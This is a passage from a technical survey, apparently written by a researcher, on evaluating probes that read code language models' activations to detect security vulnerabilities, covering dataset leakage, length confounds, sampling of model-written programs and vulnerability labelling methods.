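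This leakage can lower scores as well as inflate them. In most of the 57%, the near-copy was the function's own repaired version, which has the opposite label, so a probe that merely remembered the training function would get the test function wrong. Other copies inflate the score. For example, Ding and colleagues describe a commit that fixed the same flaw in the same way in several functions, which the original dataset had scattered across training and test data. So when a study splits its functions at random, as Yu and colleagues did within each type of flaw, it's hard to tell whether leakage has raised or lowered the result.

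Keeping whole projects together, as Wiryadi did, prevents most of this leakage, but it doesn't make the test set varied. The Linux kernel supplies 75% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions, and in the test set that Ouchebara and Dupont recommend, only 337 of 1,548 vulnerable functions come from other projects. A single score on that set would mostly measure performance on kernel code. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) examined 90 datasets where leakage could occur and found no attempt to control it in 49 of them.

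No split protects against leakage into the language model itself. The vulnerable function, its repair and the public advisory about it may all have been in the model's training text. When the model processes the function, its activations may reflect that the training text described this code as dangerous, and a probe could learn to detect that memory. Code the model has just written has no advisory, so such a probe would have nothing to detect. SVEN is older than all five models Wiryadi probed, so this leakage could have happened in that study.

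Nong and colleagues note that contamination is hard to measure because developers rarely disclose their training data. It can be tested indirectly. If a probe relies on memory, its score should fall on vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ends, which is one reason Ouchebara and Dupont update VulSpot every month. The score should also fall when a researcher renames the variables and functions. Renaming is a form of code obfuscation, which Sallou and colleagues propose, according to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026). The size of the effect on vulnerability probes seems to be unknown.

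### Differences that come with the repair

Even if every label is correct and no data has leaked, the vulnerable and repaired versions differ in ways that a probe can use without detecting the flaw. The simplest is length. In VulSpot, the fix only adds code for 32.6% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions, and for 42% of those with memory leaks, where it often adds a missing instruction to release memory. The repaired version then tends to be longer.

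Here is an invented set of five pairs, with the number of tokens in each version.

| Fix | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a check for an empty pointer | 40 | 52 |
| Adds a missing release of memory | 85 | 91 |
| Adds a path check | 30 | 61 |
| Replaces a string-built database query | 58 | 55 |
| Adds a bounds check | 120 | 133 |

Take a "probe" that knows nothing about the code except how long it is, and gives shorter functions a higher score for being vulnerable. It ranks four of the five pairs correctly, a win-rate of 80%. For the AUC, we compare each of the five vulnerable functions with each of the five repaired ones, and the vulnerable one is shorter in 16 of the 25 combinations:

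$$\text{AUC} = \frac{5 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 1}{25} = 0.64.$$

The direction that Melo, Catarino and colleagues found in real C functions had a similarly high win-rate and modest AUC. Their direction may measure something other than length, but we would see the same pattern if it measured length, so the pattern alone is not evidence that it measures anything more.

Length can also affect a probe's inputs through the way they are calculated. Most of Wiryadi's probes used the maximum of each activation across the function, and a maximum tends to be larger when it is taken over more values. A longer function will therefore tend to give larger inputs even if nothing in it concerns security.

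Other cues are just as easy to find. A developer who repairs the tar function described earlier might rename it `safe_unpack` and add a comment about path traversal. VulSpot has a flag for "fixes" that change only comments. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* gives some evidence that models rely on such cues, because the models it tested flagged harmless changes that contained familiar signs of security work. Those models were trained to spot security patches, so the result is only suggestive for probes.

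If a probe depends on signs of repair, it should do well on fixes that add a check and badly on fixes that reorder or replace code. It may do worse than chance on programs a model writes from scratch. For example, a Python program can read a YAML file securely with `yaml.safe_load(f)` or insecurely with `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)`. The secure call is shorter, so our length probe would rank the two in the wrong order. A researcher can catch the crudest cases by giving a classifier only the text, but this detects only the cues that the classifier can use.

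### Code that the model did not write

A probe trained on a fixed collection learns from one kind of activation, and the own-output claim is about another. Write $f$ for the computation that turns text into activations. In the fixed collection, human programmers wrote the program $x$, and the model reads it after some text $c$, perhaps a request to review it or nothing at all. During ordinary use, the model draws its own response $r$ after a coding prompt $p$:

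$$h_{\text{read}} = f(c, x), \quad x \sim \text{human programmers}, \qquad\quad h_{\text{write}} = f(p, r), \quad r \sim P(\cdot \mid p).$$

Training fits the probe's weights to $h_{\text{read}}$, but this does not ensure that they work on $h_{\text{write}}$. Statisticians call such a difference between training data and later inputs a distribution shift.

In the worst case, a shift can make a probe useless even though the information is fully present. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and a vulnerability in human code moved them by $(2, 0)$. A probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ would detect it perfectly. If a vulnerability in the model's own code moved them by $(0, 2)$ instead, the probe's score would change by

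$$w \cdot (0, 2) = 1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 2 = 0,$$

and its AUC would be 0.5. We would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent flaws in its own code. The opposite error is possible too, since a model might mark flaws only when it reads code as a reviewer would.

There is some reason to think that models process their own text differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token, using the entropy

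$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. On its own chat responses, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02, which means that it was nearly certain of each next token. On web text, the median was 1.74, about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. That comparison mixes authorship with format, so they also had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, all in the same chat format. Each model was least uncertain on its own answers. The gap was much smaller here, 0.1 to 0.4 for models of around 70 billion parameters, and it was absent in models of around 2 billion.

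The difference between a model's own text and text from another source also appears in the activations. G. and Lindsey grouped the activation vectors at one layer by how surprising the latest token was and how uncertain the next one was, then averaged each group. They did this for conversations in which the model had written the assistant's turns, and again with turns swapped in from a small Qwen model. The averages from the two kinds of conversation varied along nearly perpendicular directions, although the reading model and the chat format were the same. This is close to the two-dimensional example above, but the property was surprise or uncertainty rather than vulnerability, and the texts were chat rather than code. It is not known whether the directions for security flaws shift in the same way. The shift may be milder in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are common in studies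 of vulnerability probes.

Placing human-written code in the model's own turn, after an ordinary coding prompt, removes the difference between $c$ and $p$. But someone else still chose the tokens, and models can sometimes detect this. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier models distinguish their own earlier output from inserted text more often than chance, sometimes by relying on superficial cues such as style or formatting.

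Probes seem to handle such shifts better when their training data is more varied. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes meant to detect deceptive text in Google's Gemma 3 models. Probes trained on narrow data were fragile, but after Kumar added examples in other styles to the training data, they had an average AUC of about 0.98 on unseen styles. An abstract that the ICML conference lists under the title *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports that probes trained on synthetic text to detect conversations where serious harm is at stake had an average AUC above 0.91 on real data.

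So a probe trained on text the model didn't write may well work on the model's own text. But I would not assume that these successes carry over to code, because the topic of a conversation is visible in many of its words, whereas a vulnerability may come down to one missing line. The direct test would be to train one probe on human-written pairs and another on the model's own programs, then compare them on new programs from that model. The second probe would need training data like the programs that Yan and Yao sampled.

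### Other people's mistakes

Even a probe that still works after the shift was trained on flaws that human programmers made and somebody later found, reported and fixed, which may differ from the flaws a model tends to write. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared human and model solutions to common programming tasks. Size and structure distinguished the two more than security did. The human code more often had weak defaults for hashing passwords or for requests from other websites, while passwords and keys written directly into the program were among the model code's most frequent failures. The human code came from an archive, so some of its weaknesses may reflect older practice.

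The fixed collections also cover languages and types of vulnerability unevenly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) finds the commonly used ones heavily biased towards C and C++. In the cleaned data that Zhang and Chen released, the three most common categories are all memory errors, and together they cover about a third of the vulnerable functions. Models make such errors too. Livshits cites work by Chong and colleagues in which GPT-4o often left out bounds and overflow checks in C. But someone who uses a model to write Python web services will want to know about SQL injection and unsafe file handling, and a good average score on kernel code is little evidence of performance on those.

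Fixed collections become less useful over time in two ways. First, a new model may stop making a mistake that older models made, or start making one that nobody has collected. The rates in CWEval changed from one release to the next, and sometimes got worse. Second, each new model may have trained on more discussion of the same vulnerabilities, which raises the risk that it has memorized them. A probe could score higher on SVEN each year while the test became less informative. Sampling fresh programs from each new model avoids both problems, but the researcher must label each new set.

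### What fixed pairs are still good for

A defender of fixed collections could reply that sampled programs are harder to compare. Two programs that a model writes from the same prompt can differ in their libraries, structure and names. A typical security fix in VulSpot changes two statements, about 8% of the function, so the vulnerable and fixed versions differ in little else. Fixed collections also cover far more types of weakness. VulSpot's C and C++ part contains 231 types from 753 code repositories, while a model may write some of these flaws so rarely that no practical number of samples would produce enough examples. Researchers can also show the same programs to ten different models and compare the results.

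The quality of fixed collections is improving. Ouchebara and Dupont's recommended splits contain no near-copies of test functions in the training data. Zhang and Chen have released 15,890 distinct functions with confirmed defects, along with the inputs that trigger them, after an audit that cost about $60,000. These collections are good for testing the recognition claim, and better than those most probing studies have used so far. However accurate their labels, they don't help test whether results from code a model reads also hold for code it writes, because the model didn't write these functions.

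For the own-output claim, a fixed collection is most useful for training a probe that can then be tested on generated code. Yu and colleagues did something related when they used probes trained on SVEN to correct a model's activations during generation. A simpler experiment is to let the model write many programs from ordinary prompts, without intervening, and check whether a probe trained on human code scores the vulnerable programs higher than secure ones from the same prompt. If it does, that is fairly strong evidence, since a probe trained only on human code can't have learned to exploit the model's habits. Cues that human and generated code share, such as an extra `if` in the secure version, would still need to be ruled out. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or may lie in a different direction, and fitting a new probe to the model's own programs is the way to find out.

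## Sampling programs from the model under test

Fitting a probe to a model's own code requires many programs from that model, some vulnerable and some secure, written under prompts that ask for neither. Yan and Yao built such a collection for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, called CODESEC-PAIRS, with 9,342 pairs of Python programs, one secure and one vulnerable in each pair. The pairs cover five CWEs: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection, missing certificate checks and unsafe deserialization (loading stored data in a format that can run code). They also sampled 2,500 pairs from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, because the Llama programs were not Qwen's own output.

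### Choosing tasks and wording the prompt

A good task has both secure and insecure solutions that a programmer might write and that pass an ordinary functional test. The tar task qualifies, but sorting a list does not, and neither does a task whose wording determines whether the code will be secure. He and Vechev dropped one C scenario from the experiments for *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) because its prompt invited unsafe code and the models always wrote it.

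Yan and Yao took their tasks from the *Emergent Misalignment* study and three security benchmarks. Their benign prompt addresses the model as a professional Python developer, states the task, asks for correct, production-quality code, and tells the model to return only the code. It doesn't mention security. The words "professional" and "production-quality" may make the model more careful, which could change the vulnerability rate, but they precede both programs in a pair, so they don't help a probe tell the two apart.

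The task description needs more care than the wording around it, because it can hint at the security check being tested. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, measured how often models write vulnerable code from plain prompts with no explicit security requirement. Its printed example asks for a function that takes a file name from a web request, validates the request and deletes the image. The instruction to validate comes close to requesting the check whose absence would be the flaw. Searching the task descriptions for words like "validate", "safe" and "untrusted" takes a few minutes, and the matching tasks can go into a separate group.

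A description can also leave out too much. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) points out that existing studies can't distinguish flaws caused by gaps in the model's security knowledge from flaws caused by unsafe assumptions that fill gaps in the request. This affects tests on the model's own output, because if the prompt doesn't specify where the archive comes from, the model may assume it is the user's own backup. Under that assumption the unchecked function is fine, and a low probe score is correct. It is better to state the source of the input without mentioning danger, for example "archives that visitors upload".

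### How many samples a flaw takes

A single program per task may misrepresent the typical security of a model's code, so *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of human and AI-written C++ code, used three solutions per model and task. Yan and Yao sampled ten per prompt.

Whether ten is enough depends on the vulnerability rate $p$ of the task. If each of $N$ samples is vulnerable with probability $p$, all of them are vulnerable with probability $p^N$ and all are secure with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case the researcher has at least one program of each kind:

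$$P(\text{both kinds}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Vulnerability rate $p$ | Both kinds in 10 samples | Both kinds in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a vulnerable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | over 99% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 0.005 | 5% | 39% | 598 |

The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so a task on which the model writes insecure code 95% of the time is as unproductive as one on which it does so 5% of the time.

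The calculation assumes independent runs, each starting afresh from the same prompt. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmark code that treats the unit tests of one submission as separate attempts, which violates a similar assumption. Ten versions requested in one reply would not be independent either, because the model reads its earlier versions as it writes each new one.

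The formula also needs the rate for a single task, because an average over a benchmark can be badly misleading. On the 51 deserialization questions in SecCodePLT, a benchmark Yan and Yao kept separate for evaluation, the unmodified Llama model wrote vulnerable code 64.7% of the time. If every question had that rate, ten samples for a question would include both vulnerable and secure code 99% of the time. But if the model always wrote the flaw on 33 questions and never on the other 18, the average would be the same and sampling would never produce a pair. The 64.7% is based on one answer per question, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The rate also depends on where the tasks come from. Deserialization was one of two CWEs for which Yan and Yao found few within-prompt pairs in their source tasks, and they attributed this to the model's relatively low chance of writing the flaw on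 those tasks.

Keeping only the tasks that produce both vulnerable and safe programs can skew a probe's training set toward risky tasks. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 tasks, 20 with a vulnerability rate of 30% and 80 with a rate of 0.5%. After ten samples each, about 19 of the risky tasks and 4 of the safer ones have produced both kinds of program, so the share of risky tasks rises from a fifth to about five sixths. The remaining tasks can also look riskier than they are. A task with a true rate of 0.5% is kept only if at least one of its ten programs is vulnerable, which gives it an observed rate of at least 10%. To estimate how many false alarms a probe would raise in ordinary use, the researcher therefore needs a second set of programs that hasn't been filtered this way.

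Tasks with rates near 100% also drop out, and some of them may be the most interesting. When a model writes the unsafe YAML loader every time, habit is a good explanation, and it would be useful to know whether the activations mark the code as insecure. But the prompt yields no secure program for comparison. Results from within-prompt pairs apply to tasks where the model writes both secure and vulnerable programs, and extending them to its fixed habits requires further argument.

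### Temperature, edited prompts and requests for flaws

Temperature, written $T$, controls how random the draw of each token is. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, the software draws it with probability

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at temperature $T = 1$ uses the model's own probabilities, and as $T$ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. Suppose a program's security depends on one token, and the model gives the secure choice a probability of 90% and the insecure one 10%. At $T = 0.5$, the insecure choice's probability falls to 1.2%, and the chance that ten samples include both secure and insecure programs falls from 65% to about 12%.

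Yan and Yao used $T = 1.0$ and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach 95% and discards the rest. This setting is common but bad for finding rare flaws. If the secure call has a probability of 96% at the token where the two versions first differ, the insecure call is discarded and will never appear, however many samples are drawn. A researcher looking for flaws in the 5% range should switch top-p off.

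It isn't clear whether a higher temperature makes code more or less secure. *DeepGuard* (2026) presents a method for making generated code safer. With this method applied to Seed-Coder-8B, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct by about 12 points. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports the opposite, with secure code improving by an average of 38 points at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. It suggests that random sampling reaches secure patterns that are rare in the training data.

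Part of the disagreement may come from programs that don't work, which count as failures in *DeepGuard*'s measure. In Yan and Yao's runs without any intervention, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the vulnerability rate for two CWEs and lowered it for three. Each CWE had 51 to 70 questions, so chance could explain much of this. The share of programs judged correct fell for all five, from 59% to 24% for deserialization. Sampling at a high temperature thus produces more broken programs, and a program may be secure only because it fails before opening the file. Running a functional test on both programs of a pair removes these cases but leaves fewer pairs.

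Sampling at $T = 1$ is a sensible default because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But coding tools often run at lower temperatures, so a result should also hold on programs sampled at those temperatures.

The alternative is to keep the temperature at 0 and change the prompt slightly, as Sternfeld and colleagues did. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 rarely changes the outcome. When they drew three completions for each of 324 combinations of model and task, the outcome varied in only two. They instead made 18 random edits at every token of the prompt, which for DeepSeek-Coder gives about 2,100 versions of an average Python prompt. In the tar task, the model left out the path check when "otherwise," in the prompt was changed to "otherwiseV".

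Edited prompts suit the forecast claim because a probe at the end of the prompt gets the same input on every repeated run, so it needs different prompts to learn from. But the activations also reflect the edit itself, and some edits change what the prompt asks. In one task the model had to append a user ID to a web address. When an edit altered the words "user ID" or the sample value `aBc123`, Qwen3-Coder often added a check on the ID that it had left out before. A probe could therefore seem to predict security when it had only learned to recognise damaged examples. Sternfeld and colleagues also fitted probes only where at least 10% of the edits changed the outcome, which selects for tasks with mixed outcomes, much as repeated sampling does. When they repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.8, with ten completions per prompt, the edits had a broadly similar effect, so the fragility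 isn't limited to temperature 0.

Paraphrasing produces more natural prompts than adding random typing errors, but it can change the meaning more. A casual reader would consider "unpack this archive" and "write a robust function to unpack this archive" paraphrases, but the second will probably produce code with more checks. If most of the secure programs come from the second wording, a probe can do well by detecting the word "robust". Paraphrases are useful for varying a dataset, as long as both programs in each pair come from the same wording.

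The easiest way to get programs with rare flaws is to ask the model for them. Yan and Yao's vulnerability-eliciting prompt repeats the benign prompt and adds a requirement that the code include a named type of vulnerability, built in naturally and without any mention of it. This produces many vulnerable programs, but they are not the kind that the own-output claim is about.

### From samples to pairs

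After the samples are labelled (CODESEC-PAIRS used CodeQL for this, a tool that checks source code without running it), the next step is to remove duplicates. A second copy of a program adds no information, and copies can end up in both the training and test data, as can programs that differ only in spacing or variable names. The number of copies is still worth recording because the vulnerability rate should include them.

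Yan and Yao then built two sets of pairs. In within-prompt pairs, both programs come from the benign prompt. In cross-prompt pairs, the secure program comes from the benign prompt and the vulnerable one from the eliciting prompt. The table shows the number of pairs in each set. Its last two columns give the percentages of within-prompt pairs that GPT-4.1 judged to differ by a single focused change and by a substantial rewrite.

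| Weakness | Within-prompt pairs | Cross-prompt pairs | Single change (%) | Substantial rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 1,344 | 1,813 | 8 | 43 |
| Cross-site scripting | 1,723 | 2,229 | 7 | 30 |
| Code injection | 400 | 467 | 6 | 26 |
| Missing certificate checks | 393 | 251 | 9 | 50 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 400 | 322 | 9 | 22 |
| Total | 4,260 | 5,082 | | |

The probes are trained only on the 4,260 within-prompt pairs. In a cross-prompt pair, only the vulnerable program follows a request for a vulnerability. Attention can carry information about that request to every later token, so a probe could separate vulnerable from secure programs perfectly by detecting the request, even if the activations held no information about the code. That probe would be useless on ordinary prompts, which don't ask for vulnerabilities.

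Yan and Yao give some evidence that the wording of a prompt affects the activations of the response. When they added a list of security hints to the prompt, the average output of one attention head per CWE shifted by about 0.13 on that head's natural scale, compared with 0.02 between ordinary prompts. They measured this only where the hints made a vulnerable program secure, so the shift includes any effect of the new code. But the shift was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates secure from vulnerable programs at the same head, which suggests that much of it came from something other than security.

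They use the cross-prompt pairs only in the experiment that switches off attention heads. There they feed both programs to the model after the benign prompt, so the request for a flaw is no longer in the context. The text is still unusual, because a flaw that a model plants on instruction may look different from one it writes by accident.

Within-prompt pairs are also less closely matched than pairs in the fixed collections. A security fix in those collections typically changes a couple of statements, but fewer than one within-prompt pair in ten differs by a single change. In one path traversal pair, both programs let a customer submit a product review. The vulnerable one appends the text to a file, while the secure one defines a database table and a web form, so a probe could tell them apart by the word `db`. Researchers can get closer matches by cutting off a sampled program shortly before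 the call to `extractall` and sampling several continuations from there. The programs are then identical up to that point, and the model has still chosen every token. This works only for flaws that the model hasn't already settled by then, so it can supplement full samples but not replace them.

The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence. If a prompt yields five secure and five vulnerable programs, they combine into 25 pairs, so 1,344 pairs could come from as few as 54 such prompts. Yan and Yao describe their 80/20 division into training and validation data as a split of pairs. This kind of split can put the same secure program in a training pair with one vulnerable program and in a validation pair with another, so that the probe was already trained on that program's label. Keeping all programs from a prompt in the same set prevents this. Uncertainty estimates should also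 be based on the number of prompts, since programs from the same prompt resemble each other far more than programs from different prompts.

### Re-running saved programs

Because teacher forcing reproduces the activations from generation apart from rounding, researchers can save the programs and compute the activations later by running the model on the original prompt followed by the program. Temperature and top-p don't affect the activations for a given text. Data counts as model-generated if the model produced the text in that context, regardless of when the activations are recorded. Activations recorded on someone else's code therefore show the model reading, even if they are recorded live.

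It makes sense to keep the tokens of every program permanently and compute activations only for the layers and positions that a given analysis needs, because tokens take far less storage. At two bytes per number, the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes about 262 kilobytes per token across all layers. A program of 300 tokens therefore takes 79 megabytes, and 10,000 such programs take nearly 800 gigabytes. The tokens of all 10,000 programs fit in about 12 megabytes.

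The tokens have to be saved as the numbers the model used, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as `H` and `AVING`. When software later splits the same text into tokens, it may produce `HAV` and `ING`. The vectors then differ at these tokens and at later ones, which draw on them. Code has many places where this can happen, such as long compound names and runs of spaces. vLLM's server has an option to return the token numbers along with the text.

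"Apart from rounding" needs some qualification. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that BF16, a 16-bit number format that Yan and Yao also used, rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1. Such rounding makes a total depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of variation is how many requests the software handles at once, which changes that order. The differences are normally tiny, but larger ones can appear between two programs that run the same model. Yao, Liu and colleagues compared vLLM with FSDP, a system for training models, and found tokens to which one gave a probability near 1 and the other near 0. It is safest to compute all activations, for secure and vulnerable programs alike, with the same software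 and settings, so that any distortion affects both kinds equally.

A wrong context does more damage than rounding, and it is easy to overlook. A chat template wraps the user's words in markers and often adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions at the start. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 shows a system message that gives the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin noticed that an update to one model's files had added such a message by default. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy found a template that inserts the current date. Suppose a researcher samples programs in March, finds too few vulnerable ones, and draws more in June. Most of the vulnerable programs then follow a June date, so the probe can use the month to tell them from the safe ones.

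A small change to the system prompt may affect what the model writes. Jiang and colleagues gave the same Claude model two agent names in the system prompt, and its reliability score was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. The difference may be partly chance, because it comes from a single run with ten tasks and eight attempts at each.

Models that reason before they answer make it harder to reproduce the original context in a re-run. The standard template for Alibaba's Qwen3 removes the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, though eewer's modified version, *Qwen3-4B-Thinking-Preservation*, changes this. Even with reasoning switched off, the template inserts an empty reasoning block before the answer, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* adds that coding agents often shorten or summarise their own history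 as it grows. If the model considered hostile file names in its reasoning and the re-run omits that passage, the activations may lack a signal that was present when the model wrote the code.

Researchers can also change the context deliberately, for instance by adding a request for a security review to test whether the signal depends on that request. To check for accidental changes, they can save the probability the model gave each token when it was sampled, before any temperature adjustment, and compare it with the token's probability in the re-run. Small differences throughout come from rounding. If a token's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.03, the most likely cause is a different prompt.

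## Deciding which sampled programs are vulnerable

A program in a fixed collection gets its label, which may be unreliable, from a past repair. A newly sampled program has no repair history, so the researcher has to label it using a static analyser such as CodeQL, a test that attacks the program, another language model, or human review. Each method makes different mistakes, and a probe trained on the labels can learn to reproduce those mistakes as well as detect vulnerabilities.

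### Rules applied to the source code

A static analyser checks source code against a set of rules. CodeQL turns the code into a database that includes how data flows through the program, and each rule is a query on that database. For the tar function, a rule might look for an archive from an untrusted source that reaches `extractall` without a check. It would flag the unchecked version, and might also flag the checked version if its author didn't anticipate that form of check. If the file contains no upload or web request that supplies the archive, a rule that requires an untrusted source may flag neither version.

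In *CWEval* (2025), Peng, Cui and colleagues give the example of a CodeQL rule that detects weak checks on web addresses by looking for Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It catches two insecure functions, misses two others that differ only slightly from them, and flags a secure one. CodeQL also cannot assess some programs at all. Its rules covered only some of the 25 weakness types studied in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), and in *LLM-CSEC* (2025) it could analyse only the C and C++ files that compiled.

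Rule-based static analysers have high measured miss rates. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a comparison on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. If the human reviewers were right, CodeQL found at most a quarter of the flaws. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that Semgrep, another rule-based analyser, flagged 32.4% of the exploitable web applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had written. Across the benchmarks in that study, the analysers' flags identified insecure code barely better than chance.

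Some analysers do better. The detector built for the CyberSecEval benchmark found 79% of the flaws that people had labelled, according to Santos de Moura and colleagues. Yan and Yao restricted CODESEC-PAIRS to five CWEs with validated CodeQL queries, which should also help. But they note that they don't know how many flaws were missed, and they advise reading their vulnerability rate as a rate of detectable vulnerabilities. Static analysis is attractive mainly because it needs no human work per program and no test for each task.

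### Tests that attack the program

A security test needs a program that runs, an input designed to trigger the flaw, and a way to recognise the harm. For the tar task, the test can build an archive with a harmless file named `../../escape.txt`, call the function in a temporary folder, and check whether the file appears outside the target folder. The Python version has to be specified first, because even the function without path checks passes on Python 3.14.

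If the file appears outside the folder, the program is almost certainly vulnerable; otherwise, we know only that this attack failed. The table shows what five versions of the function would do with an ordinary archive and three hostile ones on Python 3.13 or older. The second hostile archive uses a neighbouring folder whose name begins like the target's. The third creates a link to an outside folder and then writes a file through it.

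| Version | Ordinary archive | `../../escape.txt` | Neighbouring folder | Through a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | extracted | escapes | escapes | escapes |
| DeepSeek-Coder's check | extracted | blocked | escapes | escapes |
| Check with `commonpath` | extracted | blocked | blocked | escapes |
| `filter="data"`, bugs patched | extracted | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Returns `False` at once | not extracted | blocked | blocked | blocked |

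A test with only the first attack would label DeepSeek-Coder's version and the `commonpath` version secure, although both can be broken. The researcher therefore has to specify which attacks a program must withstand to count as secure. For a probe, it might be best to compare the unchecked version with the patched filter and put the versions with partial checks in a separate group, since it isn't obvious how a model that represents security should score them.

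The last row shows why a security test needs a functional test alongside it. CWEval gives each task both. Depending on the weakness, the security test may measure how long the program runs, use a tool that detects invalid memory access, or check whether a database command altered data it shouldn't have. Each task also has a reference solution that passes both tests and at least one that passes only the functional test. These show that the task can be solved securely and that the security test can detect a flaw in working code.

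It is hard to measure how often such tests miss a flaw, because nobody has a complete list of attacks to compare them with. Tests can also contain ordinary bugs, and Santos de Moura and colleagues made three minor fixes to CWEval's tests. Most of the work is writing a test for each task, and Peng and colleagues say that limited staff kept their benchmark to 119 tasks. But once a test exists, it can label ten thousand programs almost as easily as ten, which suits repeated sampling. An AI agent can also write the attacks, as in Zhang and Chen's audit, which cost less than two dollars per function.

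### Verdicts from other models and from people

A model judge receives the program, the task and usually a description of the weakness. It needs no test and works for any programming language, but requires one model call per program. The wording of the prompt affects which errors the judge makes. *Security of LLM-generated Code* prompted GPT-4o to report only flaws it detected with high confidence, which should reduce false alarms but increase missed flaws.

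A judge that is accurate on one question may not be accurate on another. Yan and Yao's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with a human on 467 of 500 programs, but Yan and Yao asked whether each program did its job and deliberately left security failures out of the label. The fairly small models that Wiryadi tested did far worse at judging security.

A language-model judge can still catch what an analyser misses. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that loads a login token with `cPickle.loads`, which lets an attacker run code on the server. GPT-4o and Bandit, an analyser for Python, flagged it. CodeQL, another analyser, missed it because it failed to track the data inside a `try` block.

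DeepSeek-Coder's solution to the tar task would be a good test for a judge. It defines a helper called `is_within` and raises an error with the text "Path Traversal", so a judge that relies on such words would label it secure. To label it correctly, the judge has to detect that the code compares paths by character rather than by folder. The judge should also be a different model from the one under study. Otherwise a probe might learn to predict how the model would later label its own code, including its labeling errors.

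Human reviewers need the program, the task and a statement of who controls the input. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a student, overseen by a faculty expert, checked 1,080 GPT-4o programs, ten for each of 108 tasks, and labelled whether each contained its one target CWE. CodeQL and Semgrep were then judged against these labels.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the disagreements between the BigVul audits show. A reviewer would easily spot the unchecked tar function, but one who didn't know about the problems with links and similar folder names might accept the other two flawed versions. At five minutes per program, reviewing 10,000 programs takes more than 800 hours, while reviewing a sample of 200 takes about 17. Human review is therefore most useful for measuring how often the faster methods are wrong.

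### Why working and secure need separate labels

Programs that don't compile can make a model's code look secure under static analysis too. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, asked CodeLlama 7B for 5,000 C programs. CodeQL flagged 48.5% of them and never analysed another 45.6%, because they didn't compile. Of the programs that did compile, only 10.9% were free of alerts. The paper reports compilation failures separately so that unanalysed programs aren't mistaken for clean ones.

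The audit *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in three methods for making models write safer code. SVEN, which shares its name with He and Vechev's dataset, adds a learned prefix to the prompt. SafeCoder trains the model further on secure examples, and PromSec repairs the code until an analyser finds no more flaws. The table gives results on Python tasks from the CodeSecEval benchmark, whose unit tests check both function and security. The figures are percentages of all programs requested, including any the method failed to produce.

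| Method | No CodeQL alert | Secure according to GPT-4o | Works and is secure in unit tests | Doesn't work | First figure ÷ third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 46.0 | 11.4 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 37.0 | 21.6 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 7.4 |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overstate security by 7 to 21 times. That ratio compares programs without an alert (first column) with programs that are secure and also work (third column), so it is not CodeQL's miss rate. For PromSec, 40% of the programs ran, and a third of those passed both the functional and security checks. CodeQL flagged 1.5% of all programs, so at least 96% of those that ran had no alert. Counting only the programs that ran reduces the overstatement from a factor of 7.4 to about 3. Even this may be too high, since some of them may have failed only a functional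 check.

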